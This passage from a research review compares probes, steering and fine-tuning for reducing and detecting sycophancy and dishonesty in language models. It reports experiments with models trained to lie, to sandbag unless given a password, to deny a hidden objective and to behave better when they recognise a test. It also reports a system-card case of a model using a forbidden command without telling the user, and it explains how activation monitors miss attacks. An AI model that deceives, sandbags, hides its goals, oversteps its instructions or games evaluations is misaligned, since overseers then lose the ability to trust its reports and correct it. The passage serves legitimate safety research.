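Sycophancy may also fail to generalise because it isn't a single behaviour. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish three behaviours that can look alike:

- Sycophantic agreement: the user says Sydney, and the model says Sydney although it knows better.
- Genuine agreement: the user says Canberra, and the model says Canberra.
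- Sycophantic praise: the model tells the user what a brilliant question it is, whether or not it agrees.

One study used sums and simple facts that the models answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, and found difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07), although they partly converged again in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

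This suggests that the model first represents agreement in general and only later distinguishes agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood. Ying and colleagues' pairs involve the same contrast, and their probes fitted on such examples also separated the two sides very well. A probe or steering vector taken from too early a layer could treat all agreement as sycophancy.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the frequency of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering along the direction for praise changed the frequency of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

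The models almost never gave in on such easy questions, so these experiments mostly increased sycophantic agreement and checked that praise stayed the same. It is reasonable to expect praise to stay the same when a developer reduces sycophantic agreement too, but the main experiments didn't test this.

The separation was also weaker in realistic conversations where a user kept up the pressure. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. But both increased the number of times the model changed sides by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

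Models' behaviour supports the distinction between agreement and praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. Under pressure, 59.6% of the baseline persona's final answers to factual questions were correct, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. Yet both were about equally likely to give more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they liked it.

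A model trained to keep saying that Canberra is Australia's capital under misleading prompts may still overpraise a user's poems. Papadatos and Freedman tested their reward penalty only on feedback about poems, so a model trained with it could equally stop overpraising poems but still give in to misleading prompts about facts. A steering vector built from mixed examples can reduce several behaviours at once, but it may also suppress genuine agreement.

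### Which of these results are comparable?

Research on probes and research on fine-tuning overlap most on multiple-choice questions where the user suggests an answer. Ying and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both used MMLU questions and studied the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each method worked much better on the kind of cue it had been built with.

But the probe faced a harder test, because Ying and colleagues fitted it on plain statements with no user's opinion, while Gupta and colleagues trained their models on one cue before testing them on the others. In a control experiment closer to the probe's test, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own answers to neutral questions. On Gemma, this achieved two thirds of the output version's improvement on the trained cue, but it made Llama follow cues more often. Neutral examples alone are therefore an unreliable basis for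 either remedy.

The evidence on transfer from one cue to another is less closely matched. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data contain only one cue, an expert who states a belief, so they can't show whether a probe fitted on stated beliefs would also work after "Are you sure?" Tran's frozen probe lost accuracy under pushback, but he had fitted it on answers given without pressure.

The numbers also can't be compared directly, because an AUROC of 0.59 measures how well a probe ranks answers, while "half the effect removed" describes how often a model's answer changes. A probe could rank answers poorly on the few questions where a model gives way to a misleading prompt and still be useful on the rest. In Ying and colleagues' data, Llama-3.3-70B gave way only 8.5% of the time.

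Even two studies of the same remedy can be hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each sycophancy benchmark makes its own fixed choice of how many turns to use, how to word the pushback and whether to name an answer. A difference between two published results may come from any of these choices.

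## Which does better when both are tested on the same models?

A few studies have tried both methods on the same models. Fine-tuning usually does better at making a model write true answers. In one study, probes were better than fine-tuned models at judging whether an answer is true, but in another they were worse. In the newest studies, neither method was much better at this than asking the model about its own answer.

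Writing answers and judging them need separate comparisons because a probe only produces a score. Researchers have to turn a direction in the activations into a steering vector before they can compare it with fine-tuning on writing. For judging, they have to ask the fine-tuned model whether a given answer is correct, such as "Sydney" for a question about Australia's capital.

### Making the model write true answers

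The broadest comparison is Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which assembles five settings where a Claude model produces false statements despite evidence that it has the correct information.

| Setting | What the model does | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood that suits its role, such as campaign staffer | System prompt |
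| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong option when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful | User's prompt |
| Password lock | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | Special training |
| Secret constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction but denies knowing about it | Special training |
| Hidden objective | Exploits flaws in reward models but denies having that goal | Special training |

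Wang and colleagues allowed labelled examples from unrelated subjects but none from the five settings, reasoning that honesty matters most where nobody can easily check the answers. In the Canberra example, they would have no answer key for capitals and no labelled cases of models giving in to users.

They made the training data in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote about 10,000 system prompts that tell an assistant to deceive users. In one, the assistant is a car mechanic who plays down dangerous faults.
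2. In half of the training examples, a user asks the assistant whether it has deceptive instructions. In the other half, the assistant first deceives the user, for instance by saying that grinding brakes are normal, and the user then asks whether that advice was honest.
3. Sonnet 3.7 wrote honest replies to these questions with the help of extra instructions to be honest. The training examples pair those replies with the original prompts, which lack the extra instructions.

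This resembles consistency training, since the targets come from a model that answered under a more favourable prompt.

To measure honesty in the harm and password settings, Wang and colleagues kept questions that the original model answered correctly at least 75% of the time under the neutral prompt. They counted the treated model as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure was less than 20 percentage points below the original model's neutral-prompt accuracy. A drop from 95% to 80%, for example, would count as honest. In the other three settings, a second Claude model with access to the relevant facts judged the replies.

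Fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. The starting rate is low partly because the harm setting was built only from questions that Sonnet 3.7 got wrong under pressure, so its initial honesty there is 0%.

Three of the five models had been trained to lie, so any further training might have made them forget how. Wang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions and web text instead of honesty data. The honesty data had a clearly larger effect.

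Steering also made the models more honest, but by less than fine-tuning. This was a limited test of steering, because the steering vector came from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant either admits or denies having harmful goals, while fine-tuning used thousands of prompts. Li and colleagues used about 300 labelled answers for Inference-Time Intervention.

The results behind the average also varied widely between settings. The best combination of fine-tuning and prompting reached about 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint. On the hidden objective, fine-tuning reached only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. In every setting except the secret constraint, sampling four replies under an honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply more often than a single reply from the fine-tuned model was honest. That could help an auditor who can check the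 replies, but not a user who reads only one.

#### Models that censor

Models trained to lie may be easier or harder to correct than models in ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore uses Chinese open models that avoid politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often state falsehoods about the topics but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge.

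The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on general honesty data in the two formats that Wang and colleagues used. The data contained nothing about the censored topics. In the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 73%.

Those percentages are based on ten answers to each question. A fact counts as revealed if more answers state it than contradict it, so a fact that three answers state, one contradicts and six omit would count. The 73% therefore describes what someone could learn by asking each question ten times rather than from a single reply.

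Part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat instructions, also made the answers more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on the honesty data did. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt were very effective without any training. Steering was not among the most effective techniques, even with a vector built from the hundreds of examples used for the probes.

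#### One set of statements, three methods

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, came closer to giving each method the same data. He used one collection of labelled true and false statements to change Llama-2-13b-chat, an older Meta model, in three ways:

- Steering: he added the average difference between activations for honest, correct answers and for dishonest, wrong ones.
- Ordinary fine-tuning: he trained the model to choose the letter for the correct answer.
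- Representation tuning: he trained the model's weights so that its activations would point along the honesty direction even without steering.

The loss for representation tuning is

activation loss = 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

where the similarity is between the activation and the honesty direction. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, 0.25 when they are at right angles and 0.5 when they are opposite. Ackerman added a smaller loss for choosing the wrong letter, which helped to keep the output from degenerating.

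The original model already answered simple factual questions well, so those questions left little room for improvement. On questions about common misconceptions, representation tuning improved its answers significantly, while steering had little effect.

He then tested free replies on 20 moral dilemmas and 21 prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie, such as one that casts it as a travel agent who earns commission on a dirty resort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 compared each reply with the original model's and chose the more honest one. The table shows the results as percentages, with Claude's ratings first, and the remainder were ties.

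| Method | Dilemmas, more honest | Dilemmas, less honest | Lying prompts, more honest | Lying prompts, less honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 60 / 50 | 20 / 20 | 62 / 52 | 38 / 38 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 / 30 | 30 / 35 | 33 / 38 | 24 / 14 |
| Representation tuning | 65 / 60 | 15 / 15 | 71 / 76 | 19 / 10 |

Only representation tuning differed significantly from the original model. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning in a direct comparison across all 41 prompts, by 61% to 27% with Claude as the judge and 56% to 24% with GPT-4. Its lead over steering was not statistically significant, so 41 prompts were too few to rank those two.

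Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly in Ackerman's test but well in Anthropic's, and the training targets probably explain much of the difference. Ackerman trained the model to produce one letter, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs to write out admissions of dishonesty, which are closer to the replies they tested. Fine-tuning also left the activations of Ackerman's model less aligned with the honesty direction than before. The model had apparently learned another way to choose the right letter. Irpan and colleagues saw something similar when training on outputs pushed activations apart.

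Representation tuning combines the two remedies by finding a direction in the activations and then changing the weights so that the activations align with it. But Ackerman found that too strong a setting produced gibberish, and that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### Judging whether an answer is true

Wang and colleagues also looked for the best way to detect lies. The simplest method was to quote a conversation back to the model and ask whether the assistant in it had said anything false. In the Canberra example, the model would see a transcript in which an assistant names Sydney, and would score how likely the reply is to contain an error.

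This had an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings, including those with models that had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when asked in a separate conversation. Using the honesty fine-tuned model as the judge with the honest-only prompt raised the AUROC to 0.88. Steering the judge lowered it to 0.54, little better than guessing.

#### Why Anthropic dropped probes

The probe results come from a much smaller trial. Wang and colleagues first tried to reproduce a result by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who had reported an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe is trained on simple statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested on conversations in which a model lies while playing a role.

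The probe configuration most like the original averages the probe's score over every token in the reply, and it reached only 0.696 on Claude Haiku 3.5. Using only the last token, the best result from a search over layers and penalty strengths was 0.816. Probes also did poorly in early tests on the model with the hidden objective and on MASK, and the team then stopped working on them.

The 0.816 can't be compared directly with the 0.82 for asking the model, because the two figures come from different tests and mostly different models. Wang and colleagues never ran a probe across all five settings, so their study has no probe average to compare with 0.82 or 0.88. They caution that methods with negative results might work better with dedicated development, and that honesty may be harder to probe than other concepts. Probes and steering had been useful in their earlier audits of other behaviour.

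One of their own results supports that caution. Using a sparse autoencoder on Haiku 3.5, they found a feature that tracks the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A lie detector built on this feature was perfectly accurate in the harm setting, better than any other method they tried there. So reading the activations can reveal more than asking the model, at least on one narrow type of question and once somebody has found the right feature.

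On the censored models, probes came closer. Casademunt and colleagues fitted them on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same assistant statement, but one instruction asks for accurate information and the other asks for false information. The probe was nearly as accurate as asking the model to classify its own answers in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and less accurate in Qwen3-32B. Asking the model was nearly as accurate as using GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. Honesty fine-tuning made Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking a better judge but did not improve Qwen3-32B.

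Casademunt and colleagues chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by testing them on ten questions about the censored topics, which helped the probes a little. The probes' advantage is that they use less compute, because they read activations directly, while a model that judges an answer often writes a long response first.

#### Where probes beat fine-tuning

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave probes and fine-tuning the same number of labels. The task was to compare two texts, for example by judging which summary is more coherent or which ending better fits a story.

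Their probe uses contrast pairs, prepared as in CCS. The prompt ends with a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice", and the researchers complete it once with "1" and once with "2". The probe scores the difference between the two activations at the last layer:

probability that the first text is better = σ(*w*·(*h₁* − *h₂*))

What the two prompts share, including the texts themselves, largely cancels out, so the probe mostly measures how the model's state changes with the verdict.

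Maiya and colleagues fitted this probe on 5,000 labelled comparisons. They fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on the same number, both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. At every size, the probes agreed with the human labels more often than either kind of fine-tuned model.

The gap was wide for text quality, where fine-tuned models did worse than even probes fitted without labels, and much narrower for common-sense questions. Maiya and colleagues suggest that qualities such as coherence and empathy are subjective, so a method that adjusts millions of weights needs more labels to learn the raters' taste. They expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough labels, but they didn't test how many it would need. They also fine-tuned on each example only once, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

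In a separate experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained probes on ordinary comparisons and tested them on LLMBar, a benchmark with several sets of replies written to fool an automatic judge. Accuracy fell for both probes and ordinary prompting, but on Llama 3.1 70B it fell much less for probes on all but one of the sets. This is evidence that probes are less affected by some deceptive texts than prompting is. The experiment did not test any fine-tuned models, so it can't show how fine-tuning compares.

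A probe that judges text well also won't necessarily provide a good steering vector. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations at every layer, the models' own judgments hardly changed, so the models were evidently not using that direction to compare the texts.

#### Where fine-tuning beats probes

Training on more varied data reverses the result. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes and a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct. They trained first on TruthfulQA alone and then on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. The last two columns give the average accuracy on eight datasets from kinds of task not included in the training data.

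| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, new tasks | Trained on 41 datasets, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the untrained model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

When trained only on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning and probes both did very well on new TruthfulQA questions but were close to chance on everything else, where asking the model directly would have worked better. When trained on 41 datasets, both methods beat asking the model, and fine-tuning improved the most.

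Liu and colleagues also gradually added more kinds of task to the training data. With only one kind, the probes did better than fine-tuning on new tasks, but fine-tuning became much better than the probes as the variety grew. Variety mattered far more to the probes than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The paper doesn't report whether fine-tuning would also work with so few.

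The most useful result for a developer may come from combining the two methods. When the probes fitted on the original model were applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations, their accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the difference of means. Both were within about three points of the fine-tuned model's own judgements. Fine-tuning seems to have made true and false answers easier to separate along a direction that already existed in the original model.

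However, that model had learned to judge answers. Training a model to stop agreeing with users might change it differently, so a developer would need to retest any probe afterward.

### Why the verdicts differ

Separating writing from judging resolves some of the disagreement, but Maiya and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both studied judging and still reached opposite results, probably because their data differed in amount and variety. Maiya and colleagues used 5,000 labels, while Liu and colleagues had up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets, or as many as 32,800. Liu and colleagues found that probes do better than fine-tuning with one kind of task and worse with many, which fits Maiya and colleagues' expectation about larger training sets.

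Probes do much better when the test resembles their training data. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted and tested on the same type of sycophancy had AUROCs above 0.90 in both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues' probes, fitted on plain facts, barely beat guessing on sycophantic answers. Anthropic ruled out labels from its five settings, so it tested probes under the conditions that suit them least.

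The same rule applied to fine-tuning, but its training data happened to be closer to some of the tests. Wang and colleagues note that half of their training examples resemble MASK, because both use system prompts that encourage deception.

Results also depend on the model, so a result from one model family may not hold for another. The same kind of probe reached 0.964 on one model and at best 0.816 on another, and nobody has explained why. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, probes transferred between factual and opinion sycophancy with little loss in Gemma, but their accuracy dropped substantially in Llama.

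Finally, probes look better when the alternative is weak. Liu and colleagues' figures show this well:

| Model | Asking the model | Difference-of-means probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base version | 59.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 72.7% | 73.9% |

Asking a base model a question is a poor way to find out what it has learned, and on Mistral the probe leads by 18 points. On the larger Llama chat model, it leads by about one point. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is far more capable than any of these models and could write out an analysis before giving its score, so a probe that would be valuable on Mistral might add little on Claude.

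### How close do the tests come to an honest mistake?

The user who says "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" holds a false belief but isn't trying to make the model lie. None of the settings described so far includes a user like this.

| Test | What favours the false answer | Resemblance to an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure (Wang and colleagues) | The user's apparent wish to cause harm | Close in form, because the same question appears with and without the cue, but the user believes nothing false |
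| MASK (Wang and colleagues) and lying prompts (Ackerman) | A role that rewards a falsehood | Partial. These match the tour seller, not the mistaken user |
| Password lock, secret constraint, hidden objective (Wang and colleagues) | Special training | Distant |
| Censored topics (Casademunt and colleagues) | The developer's training | Distant, although the falsehoods arise in real products |
| LLMBar (Maiya and colleagues) | Replies written to fool a judge | Partial. The misleading material is in the texts, not in the user's opinion |
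| Eight new datasets (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | None. These are neutral questions |

The difference matters because a model that learns to admit to deceptive instructions may still defer to a user who sounds knowledgeable.

#### A test that includes sycophancy

The closest thing to a fair comparison on sycophancy is an older study, *Generalization Analogies* (2023). Clymer, Baker and colleagues trained versions of Meta's LLaMA to choose which of two replies follows an instruction better. All the methods used the same training examples and were tested on different ones.

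They compared LoRA with several methods that read the model's internals. One of these, mass mean shift, uses a difference-of-means direction. Another, LAT, finds a direction with prompts that ask the model to consider how much of some concept a text contains. The score is

differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) ÷ *T*

Here *S* is the accuracy after training, *Z* is the accuracy of the untrained model, which picks the reply to which it assigns the higher probability, and *T* estimates the accuracy the model is capable of. If *S* is 60%, *Z* is 50% and *T* is 80%, the score is 0.125. A negative score means training made the model less accurate.

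| Test | LoRA | Mass mean shift | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (mimicry) | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

On sycophancy, the methods that read the model's internals did better than the untrained model, while LoRA did worse. On TruthfulQA, LoRA did better than the methods that read internals. Across the 15 hardest shifts between training and test data, mass mean shift did better than LoRA on average, but the methods that read internals scored near or below chance on six of them.

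This comparison uses equal data and tests a relevant behaviour, but Clymer and colleagues tested models that judge answers rather than write them. Choosing "It's Canberra" over "You're right, it's Sydney" is easier than writing the correct answer to a user who expects Sydney. They warn that their results may not extend to models that write answers. The training examples also came from other tasks, so the test measures how well each method transfers, not how well it works when a developer has examples of mistaken users.

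#### The missing experiment

No published study appears to use the same labelled examples of mistaken users for both fine-tuning and probing, and then compare the answers that those users would read. The closest recent work covers parts of this comparison.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* compares several training methods on the same 800 items, including pinpoint tuning and the synthetic-data method of Wei and colleagues. It uses LoRA for all of them to keep the comparison even, but none of them is a probe. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies both probing and fine-tuning to users' false beliefs, but as parts of one training method rather than competing methods. It first fits a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, then fine-tunes Gemma 2 models to give non-sycophantic replies.

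Researchers already have most of the materials for the experiment. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sycophancy probe on 1,368 sycophantic and 1,368 non-sycophantic examples. In each example, a professor states a belief and the assistant replies. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that only detected agreement would misclassify them. Researchers could use the same examples for fine-tuning.

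For the test itself, *THESIS-MoE* (2026) puts each question in four matched forms. The user's opinion is either present or neutralised, and the supplied answer either agrees with that opinion or opposes it. For the Canberra question, the four forms would be:

| User's opinion | Supplied answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" | Sydney |
| "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" | Canberra |
| Neutralised | Sydney |
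| Neutralised | Canberra |

Comparing the forms separates the opinion's effect from the model's usual preference for one answer. An open-ended version would leave the answer blank and record what the model writes.

A fair comparison would also need a rule for acting on the probe's score, such as asking the neutral question again whenever the score is low. It would need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, to detect over-correction. It would also need to test a third method, asking the model whether its answer is true, which requires no labels.

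## Which suits a deployed system?

The best method for a company that runs an assistant depends mainly on whether it can change the model or read its internal activations. A company that has the weights can fine-tune the model to give better answers and use a probe to look for remaining mistakes. A company that rents a hosted model usually receives only text, so it has to change the prompt or ask the model again.

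### What each method costs to run

| Method | Access | Extra cost per answer | After a model update | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | None | Train and test again | An ordinary answer |
| Probe | Activations | Very little, unless a flag triggers a second step | Test again, and often refit | Whatever the operator attaches to a flag, such as a caution, a refusal or a new answer |
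| Steering | Activations or weights | Almost none | Find the direction and set the strength again | An ordinary answer, or nonsense if the steering is too strong |
| Asking again without the cue | Text | A second answer | Test again | A longer wait |
| Filtering the prompt | Text | A call to a classifier model | Test again | An ordinary answer |

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the system.

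The probe takes almost no time to run, but it can't score "Sydney" until the model has written it. Chat assistants usually display words as the model produces them, so the operator has to either hold the reply back until the probe has scored it or display it and correct it afterwards. Holding back a one-line reply causes little delay, but holding back a long one could leave the user looking at a blank screen for some time.

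Maintaining a probe takes more work than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each update can change the activations that a probe reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues' probes kept working after fine-tuning, so refitting isn't always necessary, but an operator has to test the probe to find out.

A few hundred labelled answers may be enough to refit the probe, but choosing its cut-off takes more of them. If a cut-off gives 10 false alarms on 1,000 correct answers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, which in a large system is a big difference in the number of false alarms.

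### How many of a probe's flags are right?

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 10,000 (1%) are wrong because users misled it and the other 990,000 are correct. A probe catches 80% of the wrong answers. The table shows what happens if the probe also flags 1% or 5% of the correct ones.

| | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misled answers flagged | 8,000 | 8,000 |
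| Correct answers flagged | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| All flags | 17,900 | 57,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 45% | 14% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, most flags are wrong because the assistant gives 99 correct answers for every misled one. About 90% of the flags would be right if users misled the assistant in 10% of its answers, but only about 7% would be right if they misled it in 0.1%.

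An operator can improve these figures by running the probe only where a user has stated an opinion. If 100,000 of the prompts contain one, including all 10,000 that misled the model, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 900 false alarms, and 90% of the probe's flags are correct. But the false-alarm rate may well be higher on those prompts, because the user's opinion changes the activations.

The example also assumes a very good probe. If the scores for misled and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.99 to catch 80% of misled answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Tran's frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.649 after a user suggested a wrong answer. Under the same assumption, a probe that weak would catch about 4% of misled answers at the same false-alarm rate, and fewer than one in 25 of its flags would be right.

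What the operator should do with a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm causes.

#### Blocking

An operator that blocks every flagged answer withholds 9,900 correct answers to stop 8,000 wrong ones. That makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 1.24 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a wrong answer would have to do about 6.2 times as much harm. An operator could reasonably accept that trade for questions about drug doses, but not for questions about capital cities.

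#### Asking again

False alarms do much less harm if the program responds to a flag by asking the model the neutral question. Doing this for 17,900 flags adds less than 2% to the number of answers the model has to write. It should correct nearly all 8,000 misled answers, because the model gets those questions right when nobody misleads it. If the model also gets 5% of the 9,900 flagged correct answers wrong by chance the second time, it loses 495, and the net gain is about 7,500. The loss will be larger if users often supply information the model needs, such as facts about their own workplace, because the neutral question leaves that out.

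Replying "Are you sure?" to every flagged answer would do harm here. At the rates Aamir and Bin Adil measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B, doing so for all 17,900 would correct 1,000 wrong answers but change about 4,100 right answers to wrong ones.

#### Offline review

Operators can also use a probe to select conversations for people to read later, when a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time. A reviewer will find about 220 misled answers in 500 flagged ones, compared with about five in 500 random ones, even though most of the flags are wrong. Reading all 17,900 flagged answers would take around 600 hours at two minutes each, so the operator would probably have reviewers read a sample.

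When reviewers confirm that a prompt misled the model, they can label the answer, and a developer can use those labels for fine-tuning. This fine-tuning needs a separate check, as does any training against a probe.

### Probes already in production

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes monitor the user's input for misuse and do not check whether the model's answer is truthful. No developer appears to have published an account of using a truth probe to check answers in a live product.

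The Gemini work is still the best public evidence on what running a probe involves. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 1.23% of ordinary very long ones, and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, which resemble attacks. When setting the cut-off, the researchers weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because real attacks are rare.

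They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The same design would suit truthfulness. A probe could score every answer and send the doubtful ones to a model that judges whether they are true.

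Simple probes did badly when the input changed. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text around an attack diluted its score. The selected probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, missed 3%. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

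Attacks were harder to detect in conversations with several turns, where the linear probe missed 63% of them and the selected probe missed 26%. Pushback is also spread over several turns, and most of the truth probes researchers have tested are linear, so an operator should test a truth probe on whole conversations before relying on it.

Developers also read activations during internal testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the model used a command its instructions had ruled out to fetch a web page, and didn't tell the user. Investigators applied a tool that translates activations into text, and its output included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". This review happens offline, and people interpret one conversation at a time.

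### What developers do about sycophancy

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

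The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results. It has since said it will add such evaluations and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

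OpenAI repaired the model without a probe or new training. It first changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm quickly, and then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An operator that fine-tunes its own model should therefore keep the last good version ready, since restoring it is likely to be faster than training a new one.

Users will probably keep rating sycophantic models higher. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, users consistently preferred the sycophantic models. The study was about personal conduct rather than facts, but an operator who judges a fix by satisfaction scores could easily discard one that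 works.

#### Sycophancy in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had other AI models run about 3,200 test sessions based on roughly 1,600 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model plays the user and sets up the situation, and a judge model scores the conversation on several dozen qualities. One is sycophancy, which the card defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition".

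The judge scores every session for sycophancy, including sessions about unrelated subjects, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. An operator can't use them to estimate how often its own system is misled, a rate required for the false-alarm calculation. The definition also combines agreement with praise, which Vennemeyer and colleagues found to be largely separate behaviours. A model could improve its score by flattering users less while still telling them that Sydney is Australia's capital.

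Two other tests are more relevant to misleading prompts. The first, MASK, measures honesty under pressure. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in the comparison. The second measures how often a model rejects a false premise. Two secondary accounts of the cards, *Honesty & Hallucinations* and *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), give rates of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 77.2% for Opus 4.7 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

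Models can also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. Anthropic therefore tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sycophancy, among other things, while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. This kind of steering can help test a model even if the operator never uses it on live answers.

### The costs of changing behaviour

Reducing sycophancy can make a model less pleasant to use. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also found that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Opus 5 was slightly more condescending than the models Anthropic compared it with. Neither result shows that reducing sycophancy caused the change in tone, but an operator should measure sycophancy, tone and over-correction.

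Replacing a flagged answer can make a system behave worse. When a safety classifier detects possible misuse of Opus 5, the system either ends the conversation or passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. This fallback worsened results on several measures of behaviour because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. An operator that switched to a cheaper backup model when a prompt may have misled the main one could have the same problem, since the backup may be easier to mislead.

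#### When the task is to report a false claim

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a school essay that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A faithful summary attributes that claim to the essay. A model that changes Sydney to Canberra misreports the essay, even though Canberra is the capital.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this in October 2026 with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim, which agrees with what models believe in one and conflicts with it in the other. The researchers asked models for summaries and measured

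faithfulness gap = (faithful summaries of agreeable claims) − (faithful summaries of conflicting claims)

with both terms as percentages. A summary also counts as faithful if it reports the claim and adds a separate, clearly marked disclaimer.

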